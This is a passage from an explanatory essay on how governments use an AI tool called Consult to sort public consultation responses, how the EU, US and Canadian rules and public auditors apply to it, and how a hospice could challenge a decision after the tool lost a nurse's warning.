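Consult did worse on themes than either adviser, although the department describes its performance as comparable to one adviser's. The figures understate how well all three did, because a partly correct set of themes earned no credit. A challenger could still use them, because they are less favourable to Consult than the government's later claim that it is at least as accurate as people.

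The record is much less useful for finding out what happened in a particular consultation. It doesn't list the consultations that used Consult, their theme lists, the changes officials made, or how many responses people checked. For the model version, it gives only the version of the interface used to reach GPT-4o, so an outsider couldn't be sure of rerunning the same model. It also states that no external supplier was involved, presumably because civil servants built Consult themselves, although the tool ran an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud service.

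It also described Consult as being in "pre-deployment", with a limited number of test users. Departments have since used the tool on dozens of live consultations. A register entry written once can't replace a short record of each use.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says that Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions. People with complaints must go to the department that ran the consultation. This position is legally coherent, but the software did decide where to file the nurse's response, and the record sets out no way for her to ask for a correction.

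The department acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about using AI while preserving "the need for all responses to be appropriately read and considered", and says it is working on them with lawyers. If a person must read every response, using Consult would save little in a large consultation. If the requirement is that every important point must reach the minister, a model that processes all the responses could help, provided the department tests what the model misses.

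### Where general AI rules stop

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes systems that assess whether a person is eligible for public benefits and systems intended to influence elections or referendums. Analysing consultation responses isn't on the list. A tool that summarises thousands of objections to new disability benefit rules would therefore not be high-risk, unless it also did something that is on the list, such as helping to decide whether a person qualifies for that benefit.

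The Act also requires public bodies and others to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, which could include a consultation summary. But the duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, and a government department will nearly always claim both. Such a review may miss the same omissions as other assisted review.

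The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 encourages US agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Skerry. It also requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and provide human oversight.

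Agencies largely classify their own tools. According to Mondaq's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence*, the Environmental Protection Agency has been developing software to process comments and identify their "substantive material", and doesn't consider it high-impact. That classification is defensible if staff also read what the software passes over. If they don't, the software in effect determines which comments get an answer, and a court could strike down a rule because of a comment the agency never saw. Agencies therefore have good reason to run the high-impact tests even on comment-processing tools they don't classify as high-impact.

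Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when a system makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as a visa or benefit applicant. The department must complete and publish an impact assessment before using the system, and systems with greater effects also need peer review. The analysis of Canada's AI strategy consultation did not involve a decision about any individual respondent, so it most likely falls outside the directive.

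| Framework | Does it cover consultation analysis? | Evidence it demands where it applies | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk list | Not by itself | Risk management, technical documentation, logs and accuracy tests | Usually the supplier first, then public authorities | Before use and afterwards |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Only if the use counts as high-impact | Tests, an impact assessment and monitoring | Mainly the agency | Before and during use |
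| Canadian directive | Probably not | A published impact assessment, bias tests and sometimes peer review | The department and any peer reviewers | Before use |
| Audit offices' guidance | It can, if auditors choose to examine it | Records of governance, data, performance and monitoring | Independent public auditors | Usually after use begins |

Where these rules do require a check before use, they mostly cover the tool in general rather than its use in a particular consultation. A department could pass such a check in January and still miss the hospice nurse's point in the parking consultation in June, because the theme list for that consultation didn't exist when the department tested the software.

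### National audit offices

Public auditors have the independence that most of these checks lack. The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, published a framework for auditing AI in 2021. It sets out the evidence agencies should provide about governance, data, performance and monitoring. Audit offices in five European countries, including the UK, first issued joint guidance on auditing machine learning in 2020. Neither document is specific to consultations, but an auditor could use either to ask who approved the theme list, which errors the department measured, and whether it tested the software again after the model changed.

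Such audits can find problems. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022, and six did not meet its basic requirements. But audit offices choose a limited number of topics and often take months over each. They also tend to examine systems already in use, so their reports will usually arrive too late to affect a particular consultation. Britain's National Audit Office is not allowed to question the merits of a policy, but it could examine whether the evidence for the policy was reliable.

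Auditing Consult as a shared service would avoid part of the timing problem, because any fault that auditors found could be corrected for later consultations. Each department would still need someone to check the points specific to its own consultation.

### A challenge over the hospice nurse's warning

Suppose a British minister approves the online-only parking permits. The government's report says that some respondents worried about "slow processing", but doesn't mention patients who will die before the new identity check is complete. The nurse's hospice asks the High Court for judicial review, in which judges decide whether a public body acted lawfully.

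The hospice has to show that the nurse made the point, which is easy if she kept a copy of her response. It must also persuade the court that the point was so important that the minister had to know about it. Only three people raised it, but that doesn't settle whether it was important enough, because the scheme would fail for almost an entire group.

The hardest part of the hospice's case is showing that the minister didn't know. The ministry will argue that "slow processing" covered the warning. The hospice can reply that a minister who reads that phrase will think of queues and could reasonably decide that a few weeks' delay is tolerable. To prove what the minister saw, the hospice needs the briefing that officials sent before the decision. The nurse's row in the database, the theme list and the officials' edits would help explain how the warning disappeared, but if the briefing mentions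 dying patients, the case is weak however badly Consult sorted the responses.

The ministry may also argue that the decision would have been the same. A court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different for the hospice. The hospice should therefore point to a realistic alternative, such as letting a doctor's letter replace the identity check for terminally ill people.

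The hospice must bring its case promptly, and no later than three months (about 13 weeks) after the decision. The ministry has 20 working days to answer a freedom of information request, and an internal review of a refusal can take up to 40 more. Together these can take 12 weeks, and the ministry may still withhold the briefing because it concerns policymaking. The nurse can request her own personal data at the same time, and the ministry normally has a month to reply. If the database identifies her, that data probably includes the themes attached to her response.

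Once the case begins, the ministry has a duty to be candid with the court about how the minister decided, so the hospice doesn't need every record before it files. If the hospice wins, the judge can quash the decision, and the minister will have to decide again. A judge can also suspend the policy while the case continues, but this is less common. If Parliament has already put the policy into an Act, the court can't strike it down because of a flawed consultation.

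Before the decision, the hospice would do better to write to the ministry than to sue. A court would probably consider a lawsuit premature while the minister could still read the warning. A one-page letter that quotes the nurse and asks officials to include her point in the briefing could correct the omission in a day. It would also make it much harder for the ministry to later claim that nobody had noticed the problem.

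In an American version of the case, the hospice would usually have to wait for the final rule before suing. It could then compare the nurse's comment with the agency's published answers. If the agency wrote only that it expected waiting times to improve, the hospice could argue, without obtaining any AI records, that the agency had failed to answer a significant comment. The general deadline for such a suit is six years, but some laws allow only 60 days. The court could cancel the rule, or send it back to the agency for a better explanation and leave it in force in the meantime. If the rule stayed in force, patients could still die while waiting for permits.
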